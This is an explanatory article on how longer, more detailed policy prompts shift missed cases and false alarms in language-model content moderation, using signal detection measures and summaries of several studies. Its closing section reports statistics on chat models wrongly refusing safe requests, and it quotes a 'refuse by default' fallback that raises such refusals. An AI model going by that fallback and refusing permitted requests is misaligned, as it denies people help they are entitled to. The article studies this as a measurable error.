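# How detailed prompts change missed cases and false alarms in language-model content moderation

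## How a prompted model flags content and how its errors are counted

Content moderation means finding posts, messages and images that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do with them. Developers now use large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, for much of the finding. They write the rules in ordinary language, attach an item and ask the model whether the item breaks them. These written rules are called the *policy prompt*. Developers use the same method to check users' requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies.

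A developer who starts with a short policy prompt usually finds that the model misses harmful posts. The obvious remedy is a longer prompt that defines the terms, lists the kinds of harm and asks for reasons. The longer prompt often catches more harm, but complaints about wrongly removed posts also rise, and the developer cannot easily tell whether the system has improved or merely flags more of everything.

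A moderation guide from the AI company Anthropic gives a small example of this. It has Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, check six sample comments, three of which a moderator should allow, against a list of twelve category names without definitions, such as "Hate" and "Specialized Advice". One of the three allowable comments is "It is a great time to invest in gold!", and the model allows it. The guide then adds a definition to every category. Specialized advice now covers financial advice, including guidance on investments, and the model flags the gold comment. Anthropic presents the definitions as an improvement, and they are one for a site that wants no investment tips. But measured against the original list of allowable comments, flagging the gold comment is a false alarm.

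### From policy text to verdict

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) named this approach and contrasted it with the older pipeline, in which policy experts write guidelines, human annotators apply them to thousands of examples, and a training procedure adjusts a classifier's parameters until its outputs match the annotators' labels. Such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). It learns whatever regularities separate the items labelled unsafe from the rest. If the policy changes, somebody has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier.

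In policy-as-prompt moderation, the model's parameters stay fixed and the model receives the policy text with each item it checks. Developers can change the policy by editing a sentence, which Neumann, Turk and colleagues identify as the main appeal in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard, a freely downloadable model, to apply policies that developers write themselves, and released ready-made policies as prompts with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

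OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Palla and colleagues point out that a labelled dataset has redundancy that a prompt lacks. A few bad labels among thousands have little effect on training, but a badly worded sentence in a policy prompt can affect how the model judges every item.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in the Meta paper *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, combine a task instruction, the policy and the content into one input. The model then outputs a probability that the content violates the policy, and the system flags the content if that probability reaches a threshold τ.

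A text generator can supply a probability because, before it produces each word or word-piece (a *token*), it assigns a score to every token that might come next. *Shieldstral* (2026), a small safety classifier that answers yes/no questions about content, keeps only the scores for "yes" and "no", written z_yes and z_no, and converts them into a single number between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

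It flags the item when s reaches 0.5, which happens exactly when "yes" scores at least as high as "no". A developer who uses only the model's written answer, at the setting that always picks the top-scoring token, is in effect applying much the same threshold. That developer cannot adjust the threshold, so the wording of the prompt becomes the main control over how readily the model flags. *Shieldstral* deliberately uses wording this way in its training inputs, which include a strict, moderate or lenient instruction. One of the strict instructions tells the model to "flag borderline cases".

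Anthropic suggests an intermediate design in which the model gives a risk level from 0 to 3 instead of a yes or no, so that the developer can block the highest level automatically and send the middle to human reviewers. Scores based on the probability of the final word are less useful when the model writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning usually contains the conclusion already, so adjusting the threshold changes few decisions because, as Liu and colleagues found, the probabilities bunch up near 0 or 1. One of their remedies is to sample several separate chains of reasoning and average the results.

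The policy prompt is also never the only influence on the verdict. Anthropic warns that Claude may flag explicit content on an adult site even when the site's prompt permits it, because of how the company trained the model. Neumann and colleagues describe layers of instructions in which the model developer's rules take priority over the moderator's. Verdicts can also change with the wording of the prompt. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, sort playlist requests from a music platform into policy categories, using several versions of one policy that differed in style but hardly in meaning. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version reached average accuracies of 78.90% and 78.97%, a difference well within chance, but the model's verdicts on some requests differed between the two. *Case as Judge* (2026), which proposes moderating by reference to past cases,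 cites this instability as an obstacle to consistent enforcement when a policy goes through several versions.

### What a longer prompt can add

Real policies are long, so developers often have to decide how much of one to put in the prompt. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of Bluesky, a social network, and 26,298 in Meta's. In Bluesky's policy, 242 words describe the labels, 1,574 give the reasons behind the rules, and 1,198 give the specifics of applying them. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens, roughly 300 to 450 English words, but notes that the model gives reasonable output with policies of around 10,000 tokens.

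A *detailed prompt* is one that adds to a bare question ("Does this post violate our rules?") at least one of the following:

- A definition, which fixes what a term covers. Anthropic's sentence about investments is one.
- Subtypes, which split a category into named parts. In OpenAI's sample spam policy these include cold promotion, irrelevant advertising, excessive linking, fake engagement and phishing, each with its own code.
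- Examples with the correct label attached. OpenAI advises four to six short ones, close to the line and on both sides of it.
- Exceptions, which take something out of a category. The sample spam policy lets through a single promotional message that fits its context, such as a welcome guide for a new subscriber.
- A default for doubtful cases.
- A required explanation, where the model has to name the rule it applied or justify the verdict in a sentence or two.

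Different kinds of detail in a prompt can have different effects. A further subtype gives the model another ground for flagging, an exception removes one, and a default can push toward or away from flagging. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) wrote prompts at three levels of clarity: vague ones that only name a priority, explicit ones that state conditions, and explicit ones with a fallback such as "if you are unsure whether a request is safe, refuse by default". OpenAI's sample spam policy has the opposite fallback, which lowers the severity of unclear cases by one level. Two prompts of equal length could behave quite differently because of that line alone.

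### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

Every verdict falls into one of four boxes. If the item violates the policy, the model either flags it (a hit) or lets it through (a *miss*, or false negative). If the item is harmless, the model either flags it (a *false alarm*, or false positive) or lets it through correctly. The usual measures are ratios of these counts, and they differ mostly in what they divide by:

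- *Recall*, also called the hit rate, is the share of truly violating items that the system flags.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that truly violate the policy.
- *Prevalence* is the share of all items that truly violate the policy. It describes the traffic and has nothing to do with the model.
- *F1* combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

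Together, recall and the false-alarm rate make up the system's *operating point*. A given model, prompt and threshold produce one such pair.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure when violations are rare. If 1% of posts violate the policy, a system that flags nothing is 99% accurate. Accuracy also combines misses and false alarms in one number. When Palla and colleagues gave their model successively fuller versions of a policy, with extra facts and examples, average accuracy improved, though unevenly across categories. The improvement could have come from fewer misses, fewer false alarms or both.

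The choice of denominator can make the same kind of mistake look large or negligible. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of the year says enforcement precision on Facebook averaged around 91%, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The figures cover different quarters but are compatible, because the first divides mistakes by enforcement actions and the second divides them by everything people posted. For 100 billion items, a rate below 0.1% could still mean almost 100 million wrongful removals.

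*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays a dispute reported in the *Guardian*. Meta employees said the company's AI moderation often takes down posts that it should leave up. Meta answered that in its latest tests the newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators and find 10% more actual violations. Both claims can be true, because at Meta's scale even a lower error rate can still leave a great many users angry.

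### Separating readiness to flag from the ability to discriminate

Recall and the false-alarm rate tend to rise together, so neither alone shows whether a new prompt has improved the system. Psychologists faced the same problem with human observers decades ago and addressed it with signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account.

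Suppose that each item produces a certain amount of evidence of a violation, and that the system flags the item when the evidence exceeds a fixed level, the *criterion*. Violating items produce more evidence on average, but the two distributions overlap, so some harmless jokes produce more than some veiled threats. Lowering the criterion flags more violating items but also more harmless ones, and raising it flags fewer of both. Raising recall while lowering the false-alarm rate therefore requires reducing the overlap.

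Two numbers capture this. With H for recall and FA for the false-alarm rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. It turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.02) is about −2.05.

*Discriminability*, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for violating items and the average for harmless ones, in standard deviations. At 0 the system cannot tell the groups apart, and larger values mean less overlap. The criterion, c, is the distance of the flagging level from the neutral point midway between the two averages. It is positive when the system needs a lot of evidence to flag an item and negative when it flags readily. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85%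 give z-values of 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5.

One of their examples is similar to changing a policy prompt. Research on juries from 1976 found that the definition of reasonable doubt in the judge's instructions changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they could tell guilty from innocent defendants. As with a policy prompt, the wording of the standard changed while the evidence stayed the same.

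The formulas assume that both distributions are normal and equally wide. If they aren't, d′ changes even when only the criterion has moved. These assumptions can't be tested with yes/no verdicts, only with graded answers such as the risk levels above. Gupta and Tanwisuth nevertheless use the equal-variance formulas for language models, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. They also apply a small correction to the rates, because z is infinite at exactly 0% or 100%. Their use of d′ and c is reasonable as a first approximation, but small differences in d′ between prompts call for some caution.

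### A worked example

In an invented example, a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 (1%) violate its policy and 9,900 are harmless. The developer runs a short prompt and then a detailed one on the same posts.

| | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 78% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Violating posts flagged (of 100) | 60 | 78 |
| Harmless posts flagged (of 9,900) | about 50 | 198 |
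| Precision | about 55% | about 28% |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| d′ | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| c | 1.16 | 0.64 |

The detailed prompt catches 18 more violations but adds about 148 false alarms, about eight for each extra catch. More than 70% of its flags are mistakes because the 2% false-alarm rate applies to the 9,900 posts that break no rules, while the 78% recall applies to the 100 that do.

For the short prompt, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.005) is −2.576, so d′ is 2.829. For the detailed prompt, z(0.78) is 0.772 and z(0.02) is −2.054, so d′ is 2.826. The two values are practically the same, so the extra detail only lowered the criterion, from 1.16 to 0.64. The developer could have reached about the same operating point with the short prompt and a lower threshold if the model had supplied a usable score. Whether fewer misses are worth more false alarms depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

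Now suppose the developer tests both prompts on 5,000 violating and 5,000 harmless posts, with recall and false-alarm rate unchanged. The short prompt flags 3,000 posts correctly and 25 wrongly, for a precision of 99%. The detailed prompt flags 3,900 correctly and 100 wrongly, for a precision of 97.5%. The loss of under two points in precision looks trivial next to the 18-point gain in recall. Switching to the detailed prompt raises F1 from 0.75 to 0.87 on this balanced set but lowers it from 0.57 to 0.41 on the real traffic. A developer who chose by F1 on the balanced set would switch to the detailed prompt and learn about the false alarms only from complaints.

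### Why precision depends on the traffic

Behind the reversal is a formula. With π for prevalence,

precision = π·H / (π·H + (1 − π)·FA)

As π shrinks, the false-alarm term makes up more of the denominator, so precision falls. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* gives a simulated example in which a classifier's precision at one operating point is 0.87 when 10% of items are positive and 0.39 when 1% are. In moderation, positives often make up less than 10% of items. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of 1,000 random Bluesky posts unsafe, counting all of the network's labels together. Prevalence is far lower for single policy areas. Meta put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and that of violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%.

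Researchers disagree about which curve to plot when positives are rare. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that it can mislead in this case because people take a tiny false-alarm rate to mean that the flags are reliable. They prefer to plot precision against recall. In response, *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* argues that the ROC curve hides no information, since it leaves out prevalence by design and precision contains the same two rates, weighted for one particular mix of positives and negatives.

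Someone comparing two prompts can use both ROC coordinates and precision. The ROC coordinates show whether a new prompt discriminates better, since they don't change when only the proportion of violating items changes. Precision at the platform's own prevalence shows how often the flags that reviewers and users encounter will be correct. The formula converts the ROC coordinates into precision at that prevalence.

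The conversion works only if the harmless items in the developer's test set resemble the harmless items in the traffic. Two sets of Bluesky posts show how much the harmless items can differ. On random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. On posts that Bluesky's own moderation had already labelled, its precision was 0.88 and its recall 0.97. Majumdar and colleagues judged 83.7% of the labelled posts to be truly unsafe, which left few harmless posts for the model to flag by mistake. Yet their figures imply that it flagged roughly two in three of those harmless posts, all of which Bluesky had already labelled, compared with between 1% and 2% of the harmless posts in the random set.

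## What happens when definitions and lists of harms are added

Researchers measure the effect of added detail by changing only the policy text and keeping the items and the model fixed. Soemer and Mihaljević (2026) made this kind of comparison for antisemitism in *You Frame It*, using four current language models and two expert-labelled datasets. They compared definitions of antisemitism, taxonomies that split it into many named forms, versions with added examples, and much larger amounts of conceptual material.

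The taxonomies raised recall substantially and lowered precision. The much larger resources brought no further measurable gain. Post-Holocaust antisemitism, which includes claims that Jews exploit the memory of the Holocaust, remained the hardest kind for every model and prompt.

When recall rises and precision falls on the same items, the false-alarm rate must have risen by a larger factor than recall. A lower criterion alone could cause this, as in the worked example above. An older experiment on toxic comments provides enough figures to distinguish a change in criterion from a change in discriminability.

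### A definition of toxicity

*Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, on 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments from Reddit, Twitter and the message board 4chan. Five people had rated each comment, and a comment counted as toxic if the median rating was "moderately toxic" or worse. The model rated toxicity from 1 to 10 under two prompts. One included a definition from Google's Jigsaw unit, which describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. The other gave no definition.

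| | No definition | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| False-alarm rate (calculated) | about 2% | about 38% |
| d′ (calculated) | about 0.9 | about 1.3 |
| c (calculated) | about 1.6 | about −0.3 |

Kumar and colleagues published the first three rows. The last three are calculated from their rounded numbers. When half the set is toxic, the false-alarm rate equals recall × (1 − precision) / precision. This is 0.12 × 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.02, without the definition, and 0.84 × 0.31 / 0.69, or about 0.38, with it. The other two rows come from the formulas for d′ and c.

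Adding the definition raised the share of toxic comments the model caught from about one in eight to about five in six, but the model then also flagged more than a third of the harmless ones. The definition lowered the model's threshold for flagging (the criterion) by nearly two standard deviations, while its ability to tell toxic comments from harmless ones (d′) rose by less than half of one. The d′ without the definition is a rough estimate because it rests on only about eleven false alarms, and a single pair of prompts can't establish a general rule. Gupta and Tanwisuth's controlled tests distinguish criterion from discriminability more directly.

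Another set of figures from the same experiment suggests that the gain in d′ is real. For the prompt with the definition, Kumar and colleagues reported precision and recall on the full set of 10,000 comments at each rating a developer might use as the threshold for flagging. By the same calculation, d′ stays at about 1.3 for every threshold from 4 to 9, as the theory predicts when only the threshold changes, while c rises from about −0.5 to about 1.0. At a threshold of 9, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.34, both higher than the prompt without the definition achieved on the smaller sample. A developer could have kept the definition and removed most of the false alarms with a stricter threshold. Kumar and colleagues don't report results across thresholds for the prompt without a definition, so it is unknown how much a more lenient threshold would have raised its low recall.

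The rise in accuracy from 0.54 to 0.73 again depends on a balanced sample. In the Reddit communities that Kumar and colleagues later followed, moderators removed about 2% of comments on average. If 200 of 10,000 comments were toxic and the rates of missed cases and false alarms stayed the same, the model without the definition would catch 24 toxic comments and wrongly flag about 210 harmless ones. With the definition, it would catch 168 and wrongly flag about 3,700.

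### Extra rules and a new model version on Reddit

Kumar and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 as a moderator for 95 Reddit communities, comparing its verdicts with the human moderators' decisions. Each prompt contained the community's description and its own rules. For three communities, the researchers then added the comment rules from Reddiquette, Reddit's site-wide code of conduct.

On r/movies, the extra rules raised recall from 0.68 to 0.72 and lowered precision from 0.95 to 0.92. On r/IAmA, where people answer questions from the public, recall rose from 0.37 to 0.40 and precision fell from 0.84 to 0.82. By the same calculation as before, the false-alarm rate rose from about 4% to 6% on r/movies and from about 7% to 9% on r/IAmA, while d′ fell slightly on both. These changes were in the same direction as those from the toxicity definition but far smaller, likely because these prompts already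 contained a list of rules and Reddiquette added little that was new.

In r/askscience, by contrast, adding the platform rules raised precision from 0.87 to 0.95 while recall stayed at 0.11. This amounts to roughly five fewer false alarms, because the model correctly flagged only about 55 of the 500 removed comments. Replacing the rules with the sentence "Let's think step by step", which contains no policy, produced the same precision and recall, so the result is weak evidence that the content of the rules helped.

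Changing the model had a much larger effect than adding the rules. Kumar and colleagues ran the same prompts on the same comments with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. Median recall across the communities fell from 63% to 40%, and median precision rose from 75% to 83%. If the medians are treated as one system's results on a balanced test set, which is only an approximation, d′ is about 1.1 for both versions and c rises from about 0.2 to about 0.8. On that reading, the update made the model less likely to flag comments but did not change how well it distinguished violations from acceptable comments. A developer who had tuned a prompt in the spring to catch more violations could have lost that gain in the summer, even with the same prompt.

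### When more detail means fewer flags

On Bluesky, by contrast, more detailed policy text reduced flagging. Majumdar and colleagues gave a range of models 1,000 random posts with four versions of the policy: the label descriptions alone, the descriptions with the reasons behind the rules, the descriptions with specific rules for applying them, and all of these together. The models flagged the most posts with the descriptions alone, far more than the human annotators did. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. Adding the reasons to the rules raised flagging slightly.

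Each model gave the same verdict on 95% to 96% of posts when the policy text changed, so the halving came from a small share of the posts. Few of the random posts violated the policy, so different verdicts on a few percent of them were enough to change precision a great deal. Detail mattered less on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, where violations were common. F1 on those posts was high with every version of the policy and changed little.

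The starting prompts help explain why this result differs from that of the toxicity experiment. Without a definition, GPT-3.5 had only the word "toxic" to go on. The shortest Bluesky prompt already listed harms, including "rude or impolite content" and a catch-all label for other unsafe content, with almost nothing to limit them. The longer version added scope notes for most labels and exceptions to the labels for rude, intolerant and threatening posts. In these two cases, replacing a bare word with a broad description increased flagging, and adding limits to broad descriptions reduced it.

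The starting prompt can't be the whole explanation, because different models can react differently to the same definition. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) broke twenty published definitions of hate speech into fourteen elements, such as the target of the attack, the characteristics attacked and the possible consequences. They built new definitions from these elements, keeping the wording constant, and tested them on three small, now old models with three datasets.

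Even without a definition, Meta's Llama-3 tended to flag harmless content. Adding one made it miss less hate speech but seemed to increase its false alarms. Mistral missed a lot of hate speech without a definition, but adding one mainly reduced its false alarms. Google's Flan-T5 did better with every definition than with none, and longer definitions tended to help it more.

Melis and colleagues measure performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless items. On HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, Llama-3 scored 84.8 without a definition and at most 80.1 with one. The researchers suspect that the model had seen HateCheck in training, which would inflate its score without a definition. Mistral's score rose from 78.6 to 81.7, but only with a long definition that listed characteristics, consequences and implicit forms of hate. Even the definition that a dataset's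 creators had used was rarely the best choice.

### Definitions of antisemitism on real and invented events

Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, found a similar split between two models. They used reports of antisemitic incidents, which include assaults and vandalism as well as speech. The AMCHA Initiative had collected 4,410 from university campuses, and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) had collected 4,522 from across the United States. Since all of these were antisemitic, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write reports of harmless events, such as a Passover seder or a Jewish folk dance class. They then asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller Meta model, whether each report described an antisemitic event, both with and without definitions of antisemitism and its subtypes in the prompt.

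| Share flagged as antisemitic | GPT-4o, no definitions | GPT-4o, definitions | Llama, no definitions | Llama, definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMCHA incidents | 93.6% | 93.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| ADL incidents | 97.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Harmless invented events | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 13.4% |

Adding definitions increased Llama's false alarms more than eightfold and produced almost no extra detections. Its recall was already above 98%, so lowering the threshold for flagging content could add few detections. For GPT-4o, the definitions made no difference on the AMCHA incidents but raised the miss rate on the ADL incidents from 2.4% to 9.2%.

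GPT-4o's zero false alarms call for some scepticism, because the model was judging articles it had written itself about only twelve kinds of plainly benign event, such as folk dance classes. Halevy and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with the definitions on 224 real articles from campus newspapers, selected with keywords about Jews, Israel, Palestine and Gaza. The model caught ten of the nineteen articles that reported antisemitic incidents. Its precision was 27%, which implies about 27 false alarms among the 205 harmless articles. That is a false-alarm rate of about 13%, compared with zero on the invented articles. The researchers did not run the prompt without definitions on the real articles, so the figures show how hard realistic harmless articles are to classify, but not whether the definitions made the results worse.

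### Definitions and examples do different work

Halevy and colleagues also asked the models which kind of incident each AMCHA report described. For types that mostly involve speech, definitions raised GPT-4o's weighted F1 (the average across types, weighted by how common each type is) from 56% to 67%. The largest gains were in genocidal expression, from 57% to 74%, and historical antisemitism, from 62% to 75%. These labels cover conspiracy myths and coded references that a reader may not recognise from the name alone. For types that mostly involve physical action, definitions made no difference or made results slightly worse, while a prompt with one labelled example per type raised the weighted F1 from 56% to 66%.

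Examples helped with action types, but they account for only part of the gain over the baseline prompt. The prompt with examples also told the model to assume that every event was antisemitic, and the baseline prompt did not. On suppression of Jewish students' speech or movement, that assumption alone raised F1 from 54% to 62%, and the examples added four more points. On destruction of property, the assumption made almost no difference and the examples added about seven points.

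These scores measure how well the model sorts incidents it has already found, so they don't show whether definitions or examples would change how many harmless reports it flags. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) tests detection, but its most successful prompt also guides the model's reasoning, so the study can't isolate the effect of a definition.

To compare examples with written policy for flagging posts, Majumdar and colleagues replaced the detailed policy in the Bluesky experiment with ten typical posts per label and ten safe posts, keeping only the short label descriptions. On random posts, GPT-5.6's recall rose from 0.58 to 0.88 and its precision fell from 0.31 to 0.27. For Google's open model Gemma 4, recall rose from 0.67 to 0.92 and precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31. Gemini 3.5's results hardly changed.

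Each of the two gains in recall comes from fewer than ten posts, because so few of the random posts were unsafe. Gemma 4's setup also made flags more likely. Its examples didn't fit into one prompt, so the researchers ran three separate checks, for sexual, graphic and hostile content, and flagged a post if any of them found a violation.

### How much detail a model can use

*You Frame It* found no measurable benefit from very large resources, and Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) offer a possible reason in *Much Ado about Prompting*. They turned codebooks that economists had written for human annotators into prompts with varying amounts of information. One task was to decide whether a message in an economic game contained a promise or only empty talk. Two others were to rate how many steps ahead a player was reasoning, on a numbered scale from game theory. The shortest prompts reduced the instructions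 to one line, while the full ones were 1,000 to 1,500 words long.

On the promise task, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 73.2% with the one-line version and 74.2% with the full text, which is not a significant difference. On the two reasoning tasks, the full text raised its accuracy from 47.4% to 81.3% and from 49.6% to 81.0%. Çelebi and Penczynski's explanation is that the model can already recognise promises, because its training text contains many of them, but has to learn the game theorists' scale from the prompt.

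Padding the full codebooks with 50% to 275% more words of relevant explanation did not significantly change GPT 5.4's accuracy, and neither did adding the same amount of irrelevant text. The codebooks already contained what the model could use. Smaller models did worse with extra text. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B, for instance, gained from full category definitions on the reasoning tasks, but adding long background sections reduced its accuracy.

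Examples helped even where definitions did not. Adding 21 worked examples raised GPT 5.4's accuracy on the promise task by 16.6 points over the one-line prompt, and by 14 points when the prompt already included the full text. This resembles the pattern for antisemitic acts. The model can presumably identify promises and vandalism without a definition, but examples can still show what these particular annotators counted as a promise. This is only a conjecture, because the promise codebook also supplied more examples per category than the other two, and Çelebi and Penczynski could not separate the two effects.

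Their results should be applied to moderation with caution. They report accuracy and weighted F1 but not recall or false-alarm rates, so the flat result on promises could hide a fall in missed cases and a rise in false alarms, or the reverse. They also scored only messages on which two annotators had agreed, which excluded many of the borderline cases that policy details are meant to settle.

*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) reports moderation tests on a company's own text and image data, in which only the policy section on the relevant violation varied. Without that section, F1 averaged 0.68 across four kinds of violation. The average was 0.69 with a one-sentence specification, 0.75 with a section drafted by an automated method, and about 0.85 with a section written by human experts. The expert text helped some areas much more than others, raising F1 from 0.50 to 0.83 in one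 but only from 0.71 to 0.74 in another. The paper reports only F1 for these tests, so it doesn't show whether missed cases, false alarms or both fell.

Models may also leave much of a long policy unused. When Majumdar and colleagues asked for the passages that supported each verdict on already-labelled posts, Gemma 4 never cited half of the 177 rules. GPT-3.5 invoked a larger share of the much shorter lists on Reddit, 83% of 562 rules across all the communities. It used rules that forbid something more often than rules that tell people what to do. Citations don't always show what influenced a verdict, but these results fit the finding that adding more text brings diminishing returns.

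### Why the experiments disagree

Adding descriptions of harm raised both recall and false alarms in Soemer and Mihaljević's study, in the toxicity test and, weakly, in two of the three Reddit communities. With Llama-3, misses fell and false alarms appeared to rise. Llama-3.2 showed the same tendency, though nearly all of its change was in false alarms. In other cases, more text made a model flag less of something. This happened with the detailed rules on Bluesky, with Mistral when it was given hate speech definitions, and with GPT-4o, which no longer detected some of the ADL incidents.

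Added detail moved some models toward the labellers' threshold for flagging, but not all of them. The Bluesky models began by flagging too much and then flagged less. GPT-3.5 flagged about 7% of a half-toxic set without a definition, then overshot to about 61% with one. But Llama-3 already flagged too much, and definitions made this worse. Mistral already missed too much, and definitions mainly reduced its false alarms. The small models may be reacting simply to more text about hate, or they may be unable to apply the limits in a definition. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

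Naming a harm in the prompt without defining it can also increase false alarms. Prosser and Edwards (2024), in *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, gave six models eight real conversations, none of which involved grooming, and asked whether a participant was "at risk" or "at risk of online grooming". Models more often found grooming that wasn't there when the question mentioned it. The researchers scored answers from 2, for correctly finding no grooming, down to −2, for finding it with harmful reasoning. On one conversation between two teenagers, the average for Meta's LLaMA 2 fell from 2 to −1.8 with the more specific question. Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself, since a model asked only about "risk" has less reason to mention grooming at all. Because none of the conversations involved grooming, the test also can't show whether the specific question would have caught more real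 cases.

A definition adds more information when a label is technical or refers to coded speech than when it names an assault. Halevy and colleagues offer a related explanation for the results on their two datasets. In the ADL set, the models had to separate harassment, vandalism and assault, which are easy to tell apart, so the longer prompt may have hurt more than it helped. GPT-4o's F1 on vandalism fell from 91% to 72% when definitions were added. The extra text helped more often on the AMCHA set, where the labels are subtler.

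Errors sometimes come from the label scheme. AMCHA sorts each incident into either "targeting" or "expression", and when both apply, its staff always choose "targeting". The definitions in the prompt omitted this rule, and the models labeled swastika graffiti "expression". This was a reasonable reading of the text they had, but it was scored as an error. Explaining the two terms further would not have fixed this, but a sentence saying which label takes priority might have.

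A correct flag can also count as a false alarm if the human label is wrong. When two people reviewed GPT-3.5's mistakes in the Reddit community r/worldnews, they sided with the model in 48% of its supposed false alarms. One was a direct insult that broke the community's rules but that the moderators had left up. The model's precision was 6.2% on live Reddit comments, compared with 83% on the balanced set. Violations are rarer among live comments, which explains much of the drop, but violations that moderators missed probably explain some of it too. In an earlier trial of another moderation tool, Reddit moderators said they would have removed 95% of the flagged comments that had stayed up. If a more detailed prompt leads a model to flag violations that moderators overlooked, those flags will count as new false alarms.

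## Flagging more readily versus telling harmful from harmless

In Kumar and colleagues' toxicity test, adding a definition lowered the criterion a lot and raised discriminability a little, but that result comes from one pair of prompts on one old model. Gupta and Tanwisuth ran a much larger test of whether more explicit instructions make a model better at telling harmful from harmless or only more likely to act. They studied chat models refusing requests, so their result doesn't apply directly to moderation.

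### Seventy-two prompts and thirteen models

The researchers varied the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places ahead of a user's message. They wrote eight families of prompts, each prioritising something different: answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, following the higher-ranking instruction, distrusting quoted text, giving limited safe help, or treating harmful text as material to analyse. They wrote each family at three levels of clarity (vague, explicit, and explicit with a fallback), with three wordings per level, for 72 prompts in total. In the refusal family, one vague prompt is "Avoid helping with unsafe requests", while the explicit versions specify what to withhold, such as operational details.

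Ten open models answered 850 requests under every prompt. The 600 unsafe requests included 400 from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 200 from XSTest. The 250 safe requests, on sensitive-looking subjects, also came from XSTest. To save money, the researchers gave three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) only 28 to 30 XSTest requests. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted the responses into six types without seeing the requests or the prompts. Only refusals counted as flags, so clarifying questions and offers of safer help did not.

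| Clarity of the prompt | c | d′ | Unsafe requests refused (calculated) | Safe requests refused (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.506 | 2.36 | about 75% | about 4.6% |
| Explicit | 0.435 | 2.35 | about 77% | about 5.4% |
| Explicit with fallback | 0.363 | 2.41 | about 80% | about 5.8% |

The criterion (c) fell at each step, and all three differences were statistically significant. Explicit prompts and prompts with a fallback each lowered it in 12 of the 13 models compared with vague prompts. Discriminability (d′) did not change significantly. After accounting for model and prompt family, clarity explained 18.8% of the remaining variation in c but only 1.4% in d′.

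The last two columns convert the averages into rates, using z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c, which follow from the definitions of d′ and c. For the vague prompts, these values are 0.674 and −1.686, which correspond to a hit rate of 75% and a false refusal rate of 4.6%. The rates describe a hypothetical model with exactly average d′ and c, so they show the size of the shift, not any real model's results. Part of the gain in hits comes from the small, non-significant rise in d′. If d′ had stayed at 2.36, the drop in c would have given about 79% hits and 6.1% false refusals.

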